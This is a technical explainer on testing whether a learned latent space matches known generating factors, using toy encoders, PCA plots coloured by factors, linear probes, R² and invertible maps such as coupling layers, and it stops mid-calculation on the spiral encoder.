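# Testing whether a learned latent space matches ground-truth factors: PCA projections, bijective mappings and disentanglement checks

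## What it means for a latent space to match known factors

A neural network trained on images or sequences turns each input into a list of numbers, called its latent vector, and computes its output from that list. The space of all such vectors is the latent space. When a computer program generates the inputs, researchers also know the quantities it used to make each one, such as the position, size and angle of a shape. These quantities are the ground-truth factors. Testing a latent space against them means working out how the factors relate to the latent vector. For example, the shape's horizontal position might be encoded in one number of the vector, spread over all of them, or missing.

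To say that a model has "recovered" the known factors can mean several things, and a model can satisfy the loose meanings while failing the strict ones. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) observe in *Who Guards the Guardians?* that papers routinely report a single score as evidence of recovery without checking that the score suits the setting.

Let z = (z1, …, zd) be the d factors. A generating process g, for instance a rendering program, turns them into an observation x = g(z). The encoder f is the part of the trained model that turns x into a latent vector with m entries, called codes. The composed map h = f∘g takes the true factors to the latent vector, and every test of a match is a test of h. Zheng, Klindt and colleagues (2026) note in *DSReg* that f need not be invertible on the observations, so it can drop low-level detail such as background texture without harm, as long as different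 factor values still lead to different latent vectors. The generating process can also lose information. For example, a square rotated by 90 degrees looks the same as before, so no encoder can tell the two angles apart.

### Five meanings of a match

The strictest meaning allows the codes to differ from the factors only in order and scale. In symbols, h(z) = PDz, where the diagonal matrix D multiplies each factor by its own non-zero constant and the permutation matrix P reorders the results. Each code is then one factor in different units. If factors and codes all have variance 1, the constants can only be +1 or −1.

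Each code can also be a nonlinear function of a single factor instead of a constant multiple of it. The map from factors to codes is then h(z) = (h1(zπ(1)), …, hd(zπ(d))), where π is a reordering and every hj is smooth and invertible. For example, a code equal to z1³ still depends on z1 alone and rises whenever z1 rises, but equal steps in the factor no longer produce equal steps in the code. An encoder that transforms each factor separately in this way is disentangled.

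An invertible linear mixture has the form h(z) = Az + b, where A is an invertible matrix and b is a constant shift. Each code can depend on every factor, so a single code may have no meaning by itself. Codes mixed in this way are linearly entangled, but the factors can still be recovered exactly, since z = A⁻¹(h(z) − b).

A bijection requires only that h map different factor values to different latent vectors, so that an inverse h⁻¹ exists. The inverse can be arbitrarily complicated. If m is larger than d, the inverse needs to be defined only on the latent vectors that h produces.

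In the weakest sense, a latent space matches known factors if some of them can be recovered from it. Formally, there is a function r with r(h(z)) = z_S for some subset S of the factors. The other factors may be lost.

Each of these meanings includes the stricter ones, except that bending and linear mixing do not include each other. The encoder (z1³, z2) is disentangled but not linear, whereas a rotation is linear but not disentangled. Bending and linear mixing both include the strictest meaning, and the bijection includes them both. For the first four meanings, the permitted maps also form a group, so combining two of them or inverting one gives another of the same kind. This is why the literature speaks of equivalence classes. If two models both match the factors up to a linear mixture, a linear map also carries one latent space into the other.

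### Four example encoders

Four small encoders show how much these meanings differ. Each takes two independent factors drawn from the standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1), so a scatter plot of the factors is a round cloud, densest at the centre. Each encoder is defined by a formula for h, without training. Joshi and colleagues build their test encoders the same way, so that any failure they observe comes from the measurement and not from an optimiser that stopped too early.

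The rescaled encoder outputs (2z1, −z2). The rotated encoder outputs ((z1+z2)/√2, (z1−z2)/√2), which is a 45-degree rotation combined with a reflection. The lossy encoder outputs only z1.

The spiral encoder turns each point about the origin by an angle of π times its distance from the origin. Its formula comes from *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026), which used it as a generating process to scramble the factors. The point (0.5, 0) makes a quarter-turn to (0, 0.5), (1, 0) makes a half-turn to (−1, 0), (1.5, 0) goes to (0, −1.5), and (2, 0) makes a full turn back to where it started. So as z1 increases from 0.5 to 2 in steps of 0.5, with z2 fixed at 0, the first code takes the values 0, −1, 0 and 2.

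| Encoder | Reordering and rescaling | Bending each factor | Linear mixture | Bijection | Some factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescaled | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Rotated | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Spiral | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Lossy | no | no | no | no | yes, z1 only |

The spiral is a bijection because it turns each point by an angle that depends only on the point's distance from the origin, and turning leaves that distance unchanged. The angle can therefore be computed from the latent vector and the turn reversed. The spiral is also hard to detect. The density of a standard normal distribution depends only on distance from the centre, and the spiral changes no point's distance, so the codes have exactly the same distribution as the factors. A histogram, covariance matrix or normality test applied to the codes alone gives the same result for the spiral, the rotated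 encoder and a perfect copy of the factors. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) calls such functions measure-preserving automorphisms, which map a space to itself and leave the distribution on it unchanged.

An experiment in *Robustness of Nonlinear Representation Learning* (Buchholz and Schölkopf, 2024) suggests that training can produce a latent space that is a spiral of the true factors. Buchholz and Schölkopf drew two Gaussian factors and generated data with a piecewise linear approximation of a rotation whose angle depends on the radius. They then trained a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that compresses inputs into latent vectors and reconstructs them. They started it at the correct solution, with the true generating map as its decoder and the inverse as its encoder. Training moved the VAE from there to a simple rotation or reflection of the data. Since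 the data were already a spiral of the factors, the latent vectors were too. In the plots, the factor cloud and the latent cloud have nearly the same outline, and only the colours, which mark where each point started, show the winding.

### PCA, probes and R²

Three basic tools recur in nearly every test of a latent space.

Principal component analysis (PCA) rotates a set of vectors to new perpendicular axes, chosen so that the first axis has the largest variance, the second the largest of what remains, and so on. Many plots show only the first two or three axes. For the rescaled encoder, the codes are uncorrelated and have variances 4 and 1, so the first principal axis is the first code and accounts for 4/(4+1) = 80 per cent of the variance. The two factors had equal variance, so this ordering reflects the units of the codes, not the importance of the factors. The rotated and spiral encoders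 both produce codes with variance 1 in every direction, so PCA cannot single out any axis. *σ-PCA* (2023) compares this to a circle, which looks the same after any rotation.

A probe is a small model that a researcher trains to predict a known factor from a frozen encoder's latent vector. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes a weighted sum of the codes plus a constant. For the rotated encoder, a linear probe recovers z1 by giving both codes a weight of 1/√2. For factors (1, 3), the codes are about 2.83 and −1.41, and (2.83 − 1.41)/√2 gives z1 = 1, up to rounding.

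R² measures how well a probe predicts a factor. It equals 1 minus the probe's mean squared error divided by the variance of the factor. If the factor has variance 1 and the mean squared error is 0.25, then R² = 1 − 0.25/1 = 0.75, so the probe explains three-quarters of the variance. Researchers compute R² on data that the probe did not see in training. Joshi and colleagues, for instance, fit on 80 per cent of the samples and score on the other 20. On held-out data, R² can be negative, which happens when the probe's predictions are worse than always guessing the average.

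With enough data, linear probes reach R² = 1 for both factors on the rescaled encoder and also on the rotated one. A perfect linear R² therefore cannot distinguish a disentangled encoder from a linearly entangled one, as Joshi and colleagues state explicitly. The difference shows up only when each code is probed separately. Either code of the rotated encoder then explains just half the variance of z1. The lossy encoder scores 1 for z1 and 0 for z2. On the spiral, the best possible linear probe explains about 1 per cent of the variance of either factor, although the latent vector determines both exactly.

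Linear probes can also give a low score to an encoder that separates the factors. In (z1³, z2), each code depends on only one factor. But the covariance of z1 with z1³ is 3 and the variance of z1³ is 15, so the best linear probe for z1 reaches R² = 3²/15 = 0.6, well below the rotated encoder's score. A linear probe's R² measures only how well a linear combination of the codes predicts a factor, which is one reason the field also uses scores that compare factors and codes one by one, such as the mean correlation coefficient (MCC) and DCI.

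### Which match a user needs

How strict the match has to be depends on what someone wants to do with the latent vector.

The weakest meaning of a match can be enough for a user who only wants to read off one factor. That user needs labelled examples, a flexible probe, and an encoder that kept the factor. The lossy encoder works perfectly for z1 but is useless for z2. The spiral works for both, but the probe has to learn to undo the winding, which takes a more flexible model than a weighted sum and probably more labelled data. A user who wants to read each factor from a single code, without combining codes, needs a disentangled encoder. Bending is tolerable there because a calibration curve for the code corrects it.

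Linear probes can recover all the factors exactly only if the latent space is a linear mixture of them or a closer match. Klindt and colleagues call this condition necessary but not sufficient for faithful linear probing. A single factor may still be linearly readable in a latent space that fails the condition. In the codes (z1, z2 + z1²), for example, a linear probe can recover z1 exactly but not z2. A high R² for one factor is therefore no evidence about the others.

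Editing one factor is the most demanding use. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a household robot that must slide a cup to the left without moving a nearby knife. If the cup's position is z1, the knife's is z2, and the robot has the rotated encoder, raising the first code by 1 while holding the second fixed moves both the cup and the knife by about 0.71. With the rescaled encoder, changing the first code moves only the cup. A bent encoder would also keep the knife still, but the size of the cup's movement would vary. If the code is z1³, raising it from 0 to 1 moves the cup by 1, but raising it from 1 to 2 moves the cup by only 0.26.

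In this example, linear entanglement does no harm to a user who has labels, because they can estimate the mixing matrix and find that raising both codes by 0.71 moves the cup by 1 and leaves the knife where it is. The strict requirement applies when a tool acts on single codes, as a simple controller or a monitor for one quantity does, or when nobody has the labels needed to estimate the matrix. The mixing makes no difference for some uses. Klindt and colleagues prove that if the cost of a plan does not change under rotation, as with straight-line distance to a goal, then planning in a rotated copy of the true factors yields the same actions at the same cost.

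### Where the question comes from

Statisticians met the problem well before deep learning, in factor analysis, which models measurements as linear mixtures of hidden Gaussian variables. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) explains that the data can't uniquely determine the hidden variables, because rotating them and adjusting the mixture to compensate leaves the distribution of the data unchanged. The paper also notes that ten measured signals have only 55 distinct variances and covariances, which together with the means fully describe the distribution of Gaussian data, while a ten-by-ten mixing matrix has 100 unknown entries.

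Independent component analysis (ICA) gets round this by assuming that the hidden variables are independent and not Gaussian, which removes the rotational symmetry. The recovered components then match the true ones up to reordering and rescaling. The usual reference is a 1994 paper by Pierre Comon, although Darmois and Skitovich had proved the underlying result in the 1950s. The problem is worse for nonlinear mixtures. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999), in *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, showed that there are always infinitely many solutions unless the mixing function is restricted, and they constructed families of them. The spiral belongs to the family of rotations whose angle varies with the radius, which Buchholz, Besserve and Schölkopf (2022), in *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, attribute to that paper.

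Later work looked for conditions under which a guarantee is possible after all. The technical word is identifiability. As Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need to Invert the Data Generating Process*, define it, a representation at the global optimum of its training loss must relate to the true factors by a simple transformation. A match is a fact about one trained encoder; identifiability is a promise about every encoder that reaches the optimum, and it holds only under the assumptions of the theorem. Different theorems promise different rungs:

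- *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (2018) proves recovery up to a separate bending of each factor, given an extra observed variable with a strong and varied enough effect on the factors.
- Reizinger and colleagues prove recovery up to a linear mixture for ordinary classifiers, if the data cluster around class centres in a particular way.
- Zheng and colleagues reach reordering and sign flips, if no two factors affect exactly the same set of observed variables and certain accidental cancellations do not occur.

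An experiment that checks one of these theorems should test for the level of match the theorem guarantees. If an encoder's output is a rotation of the true factors, it satisfies a theorem that guarantees recovery up to a linear mixture, but not one that guarantees recovery of each factor separately.

Machine-learning researchers pursued the same aim under the name "disentanglement", commonly citing a 2013 review by Yoshua Bengio, Aaron Courville and Pascal Vincent. In *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), Locatello, Bauer and colleagues described the shared intuition that a change in one underlying factor should change one entry of the representation. They noted that no formal definition was generally accepted, and proved that unsupervised training cannot produce disentanglement without built-in assumptions about models and data.

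Photographs do not come with a list of the quantities that produced them, which is the main reason the field tests on synthetic data. When Klindt and colleagues turned to natural images, they had no true factors for comparison, so they checked whether a linear probe could decode annotated ones. When a program draws the images, the true factors are known. Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2016) made an early and simple set of this kind in *Early Visual Concept Learning with Unsupervised Deep Learning*, with three shapes (heart, oval and square) at 32 horizontal positions, 32 vertical positions, 6 sizes and 40 angles. Every combination appears once, which gives 3 × 32 × 32 × 6 × 40 = 737,280 images.

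Besides providing labels, the full grid makes the factors independent, because every value of one factor occurs with every value of the others. A probe therefore cannot predict size from a correlation with position. The program can also change one factor while holding the rest fixed. Higgins and colleagues relied on this for their measure of disentanglement, in which a linear classifier predicts which factor changed from the difference between two latent vectors. Several later scores also require such controlled changes, according to Locatello and colleagues, and these are hard to get from images that were collected rather than generated.

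However, this degree of independence comes from the grid. In recorded data, quantities tend to vary together. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a circuit in which a thermostat links the current to the room temperature. Many identifiability theorems allow for such dependence, but the standard benchmarks don't include it.

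## PCA plots coloured by the true factors

The quickest way to compare a latent space with known factors is to plot it. PCA reduces each input's latent vector to a point in two dimensions, and the point's colour shows the value of one factor for that input. If the colours change smoothly across the plot, the latent space has some relation to that factor. Any stronger conclusion depends on how the researcher made the plot and what else could have produced the same pattern.

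### Making the plot

1. Run the encoder on N inputs with known factors and stack the latent vectors as the rows of a table with N rows and m columns.
2. Subtract each column's mean. Without this step, the first component may simply point from the origin to the middle of the cloud.
3. Compute the covariance matrix of the columns and its eigenvectors and eigenvalues. Each eigenvector is a direction in the latent space, called a principal component, and its eigenvalue λ is the variance of the data along that direction. Sort them from the largest eigenvalue to the smallest.
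4. Project every latent vector onto the first two components. The two resulting numbers are the point's coordinates in the plot.
5. Colour the points by z1. Then draw the same points again with the colours of z2, and so on for every factor.
6. Report how much of the variance the plotted components explain.

For the last step, *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) uses the cumulative explained variance, CEV(k) = (λ1 + … + λk)/(λ1 + … + λm). The paper treats the number of components needed to reach 95 per cent as the number of dimensions the network uses in practice.

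A plot of the first two components sometimes shows almost all of the variance. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) studies networks that learned modular addition (on a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2). In three of its four network designs, the first two components of a group of related neurons explain more than 99 per cent of the variance. If two components explain only 20 per cent, the plot doesn't show the structure in the other 80 per cent. The sign of a component is arbitrary, so a plot and its mirror image carry the same information.

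### Two plots that look similar

In a PCA plot, the labels determine the points' colours but not their positions. Two other kinds of coloured scatter plot look much the same but use the labels differently.

One comes from linear regression, where the researcher fits the factors as weighted sums of the codes and draws the fitted values in the factors' own axes. This favours a match, because the fit picks the linear combinations of the codes that are closest to the true factors. The rescaled and rotated encoders both give a perfect copy of the factor cloud. Even if 120 codes have no relation to a factor, a regression on 241 inputs explains half of the factor's variance on average, measured on those same inputs. Drawing only held-out inputs avoids this problem. For the spiral, whose factors a linear probe can barely predict, the fitted cloud shrinks to about a tenth of its true width. Plotting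 software that rescales the axes automatically would hide the shrinkage.

The other comes from what Shai and colleagues call vary-one analysis. They hold every factor but one fixed, record the latent vectors as the remaining factor changes, and subtract the mean of those vectors. They repeat this with the other factors fixed at different values, pool the results and run PCA. Subtracting a separate mean for each fixed setting removes the contribution of the factors that did not change, so the PCA shows how many dimensions the network uses for the one that did, and which ones. The labels determine which inputs are used, but the projection is not fitted to them, so fitting cannot make the plot look closer to the true factors than it is. The method requires that one factor can change by itself. Where the factors depend on each other, Shai and colleagues instead use the directions that a regression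 finds.

### The four encoders

Applied to the four example encoders, the coloured PCA plot gives these results:

| Encoder | Variance along the components | Colours of z1 | Colours of z2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescaled | 4 and 1 | gradient along the first axis | gradient along the second axis |
| Rotated | 1 and 1 | gradient at an arbitrary angle | gradient at right angles to that of z1 |
| Spiral | 1 and 1 | winding bands | the same bands, a quarter-turn further round |
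| Lossy | 1 | gradient along a line | no order |

For the rotated encoder, the PCA axes depend on chance. In any finite sample the variance is slightly larger in some direction, and PCA returns that direction as the first component, so a new sample gives different axes. The same happens with a perfect copy of the factors, (z1, z2). A smooth gradient at an odd angle therefore doesn't show whether the encoder is rotated or aligned.

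A gradient along the axes also doesn't show that the codes are aligned, because PCA itself rotates the data. Take the codes ((2z1+z2)/√2, (2z1−z2)/√2), each of which mixes both factors. Their variances are 2.5 and their covariance is 1.5, which gives eigenvalues of 4 and 1. The first component is the sum of the codes divided by √2, which equals 2z1, and the second is z2. The plot is therefore the same as the rescaled encoder's, up to a reflection. To check alignment, a researcher has to plot the codes directly or print each component's weights on them. Here the first component's weights are 0.71 and 0.71, whereas with an aligned encoder they would be 1 and 0.

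The spiral is easy to recognise by its winding colours. The first full turn ends at distance 2 from the centre, and about 86 per cent of the points lie within that distance, so the plot shows the turn clearly, with few points outside it. A reader can see that the latent space kept the factor and that a linear probe will fail. If the encoder rotated each point by ten times the angle, the map would still be a bijection, but the colours would flip every 0.1 units and a plot of a few thousand points would look like noise. Disordered colours are therefore weak evidence that an encoder has lost a factor.

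Vary-one PCA separates some of these cases more clearly. On the rescaled and rotated encoders, each factor moves the latent vector along a straight line, and the two lines are perpendicular. These encoders differ only in the direction of the lines, which follow the code axes on the rescaled encoder and run diagonally on the rotated one. On the spiral encoder, each factor traces a curve that spans two dimensions, so the dimensions for the two factors add up to four in a two-dimensional space. On the lossy encoder, changing z2 does not move the latent vector.

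An early experiment with a trained network had the same limit. Quessard, Barrett and Clements (2020), in *Learning Disentangled Representations and Group Structure of Dynamical Environments*, trained a model on pictures of a ball that moves one step at a time on a 10-by-10 grid. A ball that leaves at one edge comes back at the opposite edge, so the positions form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. The model had four codes and represented each move as a rotation of the latent vector. The torus was visible in two-dimensional projections that marked each position with its own combination of symbol and colour.

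Quessard and colleagues drew the same plots for two VAEs trained on single images, without the moves between them. One VAE placed the positions on a flat grid and left two of its four codes unused, and the other placed them in a grid-like pattern on a sphere. Both layouts reflect which images look alike. When the inputs were replaced with lists that had a separate entry for each position, so that no two positions were alike, the VAE plots lost all structure, but the model trained on moves still produced the torus.

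However, the torus did not show whether the model had separated horizontal from vertical movement. It appeared both with and without the penalty that Quessard and colleagues put on moves that rotate many dimensions at once. The difference was visible only in the learned rotations. With the penalty, the up and down moves turned the latent vector by 36 degrees in the plane of codes 1 and 4, and the left and right moves did the same in the plane of codes 2 and 3. PCA would not have helped, because the four codes of an evenly sampled torus of this kind have equal variance.

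### Variance is not importance

The components with the most variance may have nothing to do with the factors. Suppose the rescaled encoder gains a third code that records something irrelevant, such as background brightness, with a variance of 100. The brightness code becomes the first component, with 95.2 per cent of the total variance of 105, while z1 has 3.8 per cent and z2 has 1.0. A standard plot shows brightness on one axis and z1 on the other, and leaves out z2. If the researcher keeps only enough components to reach 95 per cent of the variance, both factors are lost. If the same code is added to the rotated encoder, the second axis is an arbitrary mixture of z1 and z2.

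*Noninvasive Temperature Measurements in Tissue-Simulating Phantoms Using a Solid-State Near-Infrared Sensor* (2024) ran PCA on 700 infrared spectra of artificial tissue, recorded at five known temperatures. The first component was relatively insensitive to temperature, but the second to fifth all correlated with it, so looking only at the first would wrongly suggest that the spectra hardly depend on temperature.

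Dividing each code by its standard deviation before PCA removes the advantage of the brightness code. But this works only if the nuisance has its own code, and it gives all three codes a variance of 1, so PCA can no longer order them. It also amplifies codes that are mostly noise. Vary-one PCA is more reliable, as long as the generating program can hold the brightness fixed. Otherwise, the researcher has to look at later components too.

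### Hidden components and free choices

If a latent space has ten components of equal variance, a plot of any two shows a fifth of the total variance. The ten components form 45 pairs, and colouring each pair by each of five factors gives 225 possible plots. If a researcher shows only the most orderly plot, readers learn very little about the rest.

The choice of components can also change the apparent geometry. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) re-examined networks whose embeddings, the vectors they assign to input numbers, had looked circular in some PCA plots and not in others. Each component was a wave of one frequency. Two components with the same frequency form a circle when plotted against each other, while components with frequencies 35 and 8 form a tangled loop called a Lissajous figure. Beside each plot, the paper printed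 a Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its frequencies and so showed why the shapes differed. Because the same embeddings produced both shapes, someone who had seen only one kind of plot could have described a different geometry.

The choice of colour scale also affects how the plot looks. For a standard normal factor, a scale from −10 to 10 puts 95 per cent of the points in a fifth of the colours, which can make a strong gradient look flat. A scale from −1 to 1 gives about a third of the points one of the two end colours, which hides any differences among points at the same end.

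Researchers can avoid most of these problems by deciding in advance how to make the plots. They can fix the colour scale, for instance by colouring points by rank, and plot successive pairs of components until they cover most of the variance, colouring each plot by every factor in turn. A copy with the colours shuffled among the points shows how the plot would look if the factor were unrelated to the codes. It also helps to report a probe's R² for each factor, because it is computed from all the codes and doesn't depend on which two components are plotted.

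### Factors that vary together

Colouring a PCA plot by one factor shows only that factor, and a second factor can produce the same gradient just because it rises and falls with the first. Georgiou, Gkatsis and colleagues (2026) give a clear example in *An Explainable Physics-Informed Neural Frequency-Response Framework for Shunt-Parameter Identification*. Their device uses an electrical circuit to help damp vibrations, and a neural network estimates the circuit's resistance R and inductance L from how the structure vibrates at different frequencies. They projected the 64 numbers in the network's last hidden layer onto two components and coloured the points first by R and then by L. The points form a single curve, and the colours change smoothly along it in both plots.

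Georgiou and colleagues warn that this does not prove the network separated R from L. In the six test configurations, R and L always rise together, from 8 ohms and 0.032 henries to 60 ohms and 0.3 henries, with a correlation of 0.98. A latent space that stored only R would therefore still show a smooth gradient when coloured by L. The researchers think the network has mainly learned one combined tuning coordinate.

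They name the missing test, which is to vary R with L fixed and then L with R fixed. This should be easy here because they already have a physics model that simulates the vibrations for any pair of values. If the latent space does separate the two, the points should spread from a single curve into a surface, with the colours for R and L varying in different directions across it. For data that can't be simulated, a partial substitute is to select points with nearly equal values of L and check whether they still show a gradient in R.

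### Waves and horseshoes

Curved patterns are the most deceptive because they look like a discovery. In *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, Dyer and Kording (2023) discuss a paper by Shinn on "phantom oscillations". Shinn showed that PCA produces wave-shaped components from data that are smooth in time or space, or that consist of shifted copies of one signal, even if the data contain no oscillation. Dyer and Kording also show that a Gaussian cloud, several clusters and a line drawing of a dinosaur can all have the same principal components, because PCA uses only the covariance.

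The effect is easy to calculate for a random walk. Suppose a factor s increases from 0 to 1 in many small steps, and the latent vector takes an independent random step each time in a space with many dimensions. After centring, the k-th component follows the curve cos(kπs), and its variance is proportional to 1/k². Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6, the first component explains 6/π², or 61 per cent, of the variance, and the second about 15 per cent. A comment on the forum post *the purposeful drunkard* also gives 61 per cent as a typical minimum.

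Because cos(2πs) = 2cos²(πs) − 1, plotting the second component against the first gives a parabola. Coloured by s, the points form a horseshoe with a smooth gradient. The gradient reflects real structure, since nearby values of s have nearby latent vectors. The bend is misleading, because the walk did not turn back halfway.

Shifted copies of one signal can produce more than one principal component. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* (2016) considers neurons that all carry one signal z(t), each with its own strength a and a small delay τ. Each neuron's response is then a·z(t + τ), which is close to a·z(t) + a·τ·z′(t), where z′ is the signal's rate of change. PCA finds the signal and then a second component shaped like z′, although there is only one signal. Codes in a latent space could likewise spread one factor over several components if they all respond to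 an object's position but peak at slightly different positions.

These effects also appear in plots of neural networks. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) uses PCA to follow how a network's outputs change over training, and warns that turning points in such plots need not mean anything. It treats its own turning points as meaningful only because they coincide with changes in the network's error on unfamiliar inputs. *The purposeful drunkard* warns that when a plot follows activations from layer to layer and they behave like a random walk, a pattern in the plot is not evidence of a pattern in how the layers process the data.

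Population geneticists have the same problem with maps of principal components. In many species, neighbouring populations are genetically similar. Frichot, Schoville and colleagues (2012) note in *Correcting Principal Component Maps for Effects of Spatial Autocorrelation* that this similarity creates periodic shapes in the maps, which researchers can confuse with traces of migration. They model the similarity explicitly and correct the components for it. For a latent space, a simpler control is to generate random data with the same smoothness and plot them in the same way. If the random data also form a horseshoe, the horseshoe in the latent space is not evidence of a curved factor.

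Waves can also correctly reflect how the data are organised. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026), for example, derives sine and cosine components from a symmetry in the statistics of language. A researcher needs a control or a prediction to identify the cause of a wave, because the plot alone doesn't show it.

### Predicting the picture in advance

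Many of these problems arise because researchers decide what a plot means after they have seen it. Shai and colleagues instead worked out the expected geometry before they examined the networks. They trained small transformers to predict the next token in sequences from an artificial source, which runs five hidden processes in parallel. At each step, three of the processes each emit one of three symbols, and the other two each emit one of four. Each combination of five symbols becomes a single token, which gives 3³ × 4² = 432 tokens, or 433 with a marker for the start of a sequence. The networks receive only token numbers, with no information about which symbols each token combines.

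The ground-truth factors in this experiment are the best possible estimates of each process's hidden state, given the tokens so far. Each estimate consists of three probabilities that sum to one, so it varies in two dimensions. If the network tracks the five processes separately, its activations should vary in 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions. If it tracks every combination of states jointly, they should vary in 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, of which 135 would be enough to explain 95 per cent of the variance. When the processes are independent, both representations allow equally good predictions, so the task does not determine which one the network learns.

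The dimension count distinguishes between the two options. At initialisation, the activations needed about 100 dimensions to reach 95 per cent of the variance, and after training they needed 11. A linear regression also recovered the predicted shape of the estimates for all five processes, but Shai and colleagues point out that this would be possible under either option.

The network in the main experiment had 120-dimensional activations, so it could not have held the full joint code, and its result alone is weak evidence about preference. A larger network with 480 dimensions had room for the joint code and gave similar results. Recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time, matched the prediction less closely. A simple one needed about 10 components with 32 dimensions and about 16 with 64.

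A count of 11 does not show that each process has its own dimensions, so Shai and colleagues used vary-one PCA. The dimensions for the five processes added up to 14, and the pooled data from all five needed 12. If the processes shared no directions, the two numbers would be equal. At initialisation, the sum was far larger than the pooled count.

This comparison is a weaker test of perpendicularity than Shai and colleagues suggest. Two lines that cross at 30 degrees also span two dimensions. With equal variance along both lines and a 95 per cent threshold, the pooled count drops to one only when the angle is below about 26 degrees. Their second measure avoids this problem by averaging the squared cosines of the angles between two subspaces, which gives 0 for perpendicular lines and 0.75 for lines at 30 degrees. Over training, this average fell markedly for all ten pairs of processes, but only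 within the first two components of each, the number the theory predicts.

Shai and colleagues plot the network's token embeddings on successive pairs of principal components, from 1 and 2 up to 11 and 12, and colour each pair by the symbols of each process in turn. Different pairs sort the tokens by different processes. The same plots for the untrained network show no order. The figure includes every process and about as many components as the embedding uses, so there was little room to select only favourable plots. Together with the vary-one results, the figure supports a nearly perpendicular arrangement in which each process has its own small subspace. It does not show that single codes correspond to single quantities, and a rotated copy of the network's activations would pass all the same tests.

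Shai and colleagues then added noise by replacing each token with a random one with probability ε, which they varied from 0 to 0.5. An observer can't know which tokens are corrupted, so the best estimates of the five processes become correlated, and a network that tracks the processes separately loses some accuracy. At every noise level, the networks still collapsed to about 10 dimensions within hundreds of training steps. They stayed close to 10 when ε was at most 0.05, and gradually spread into more dimensions when it was 0.1 or higher.

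Shai and colleagues interpret this as a built-in preference for separate factors. The result would also fit a simpler explanation, that the network learns the most useful directions first and the ten separate ones happen to be the most useful. Either way, at high noise, a PCA plot made early in training would suggest a cleaner separation than the finished network has.

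## Learned one-to-one maps from the latent space to labelled variables

Fitting a map from latent vectors to the known factors gives a numerical score, whereas readers have to judge a coloured plot by eye. If the map must be invertible, the score also depends on whether the latent vector contains anything besides the factors.

A researcher freezes the encoder, runs it on inputs with known factors, and holds out some of them, often a fifth. The researcher then uses the rest to fit an invertible function T that maps each latent vector to its factors. On the held-out inputs, T predicts the factors from the latent vector, with one R² per factor, and T⁻¹ predicts the latent vector from the factors, with one R² per latent dimension. It helps to scale every latent dimension and factor to variance 1 before fitting, because otherwise the fit mostly follows whichever has the largest numerical scale.

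The result depends on which functions are allowed for T. If only a narrow family is allowed, the test rejects encoders that keep every factor in a scrambled form, but allowing any function can make the test uninformative, for reasons given in the next section.

### Three families of maps

The most restrictive maps pair each factor with one code and fit one curve per pair. Each curve must be monotone, because a continuous function on an interval is invertible only if it always rises or always falls. An encoder that passes this test is disentangled. Some theorems guarantee this level of match. For example, in *Identifying latent state transition in non-linear dynamical systems*, Hızlı, Yıldız and colleagues (2024) build on a guarantee that training recovers the hidden states up to reordering and one invertible function per state.

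It is often difficult to decide which code to pair with which factor. In *Sample-efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees*, Fokkema, van Erven and Magliacane (2025) predict each factor from all the codes at once, using a curve for each code. A penalty called the group lasso pushes all the coefficients of an unhelpful code to zero together. They then choose the one-to-one assignment with the largest remaining coefficients. The curves can be straight lines or splines, which are smooth curves made of polynomial pieces. The fit does not force a spline to be monotone, so a researcher who wants a true bijection has to check that it is.

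The second family contains maps of the form T(y) = By + c, where B is an invertible matrix and c is a constant shift. If there are as many codes as factors, an ordinary least-squares fit almost always produces an invertible B, so this test is close to a linear probe. If B is nearly singular, meaning it shrinks some direction almost to zero, a factor may be missing.

The third family is the invertible neural network, usually a stack of coupling layers. Each layer splits its input into two parts, u = (u1, u2), and computes

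v1 = u1

v2 = u2 ⊙ exp(s(u1)) + t(u1)

where s and t are ordinary neural networks and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The inverse is

u1 = v1

u2 = (v2 − t(v1)) ⊙ exp(−s(v1))

The layer is invertible for any s and t. The first part of the input passes through unchanged, so we can recompute s(u1) and t(u1) from the output. The exponential is never zero, so we can always undo the multiplication by dividing. The networks s and t don't need to be invertible themselves. For example, with s(u) = u and t(u) = u², the input (1, 2) becomes (1, 2e + 1), and the inverse recovers the second part as (2e + 1 − 1)/e = 2.

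Each coupling layer leaves half of its input unchanged, so the next layer swaps the halves. Stacks of such layers can approximate any smooth map with a smooth inverse, as Gonoskov (2026) notes in *Twincher*, a paper on invertible networks for tasks such as estimating an object's position from a depth image. A coupling layer never mirrors the space, but the rescaled and rotated encoders both do, so the network needs a sign flip or an odd number of swaps.

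Gonoskov uses a different layer, which rotates a pair of coordinates by an angle that shrinks with distance from a learned centre. This layer is invertible for the same reason as the spiral encoder.

The table shows the average R² from latents to factors for each of the three families with unlimited data. It adds the bent encoder (z1³, z2) from the first section and leaves out the lossy encoder, because its single code has no one-to-one map to two factors.

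| Encoder | One monotone curve per code | Invertible matrix | Coupling layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescaled | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bent | 1 | 0.8 | about 1 |
| Rotated | 0.5 | 1 | about 1 |
| Spiral | low | 0.012 | about 1 |

Fitting a curve does not help with the rotated encoder, because its factors and codes are jointly Gaussian and the best prediction of a factor from one code is already a straight line. The last column is about 1 in every row, so a pass with coupling layers shows only that the encoder kept the factors, not that it separated them or encoded them linearly.

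### The spiral worked through

The figure of 0.012 for the spiral follows from a short calculation. Write a point of the factor cloud as z = (r cos φ, r sin φ), where r is its distance from the centre. The spiral adds πr to the angle, so the latent vector is y = (r cos(φ + πr), r sin(φ + πr)). Averaging over all directions φ gives the covariances of z1 with the two codes:

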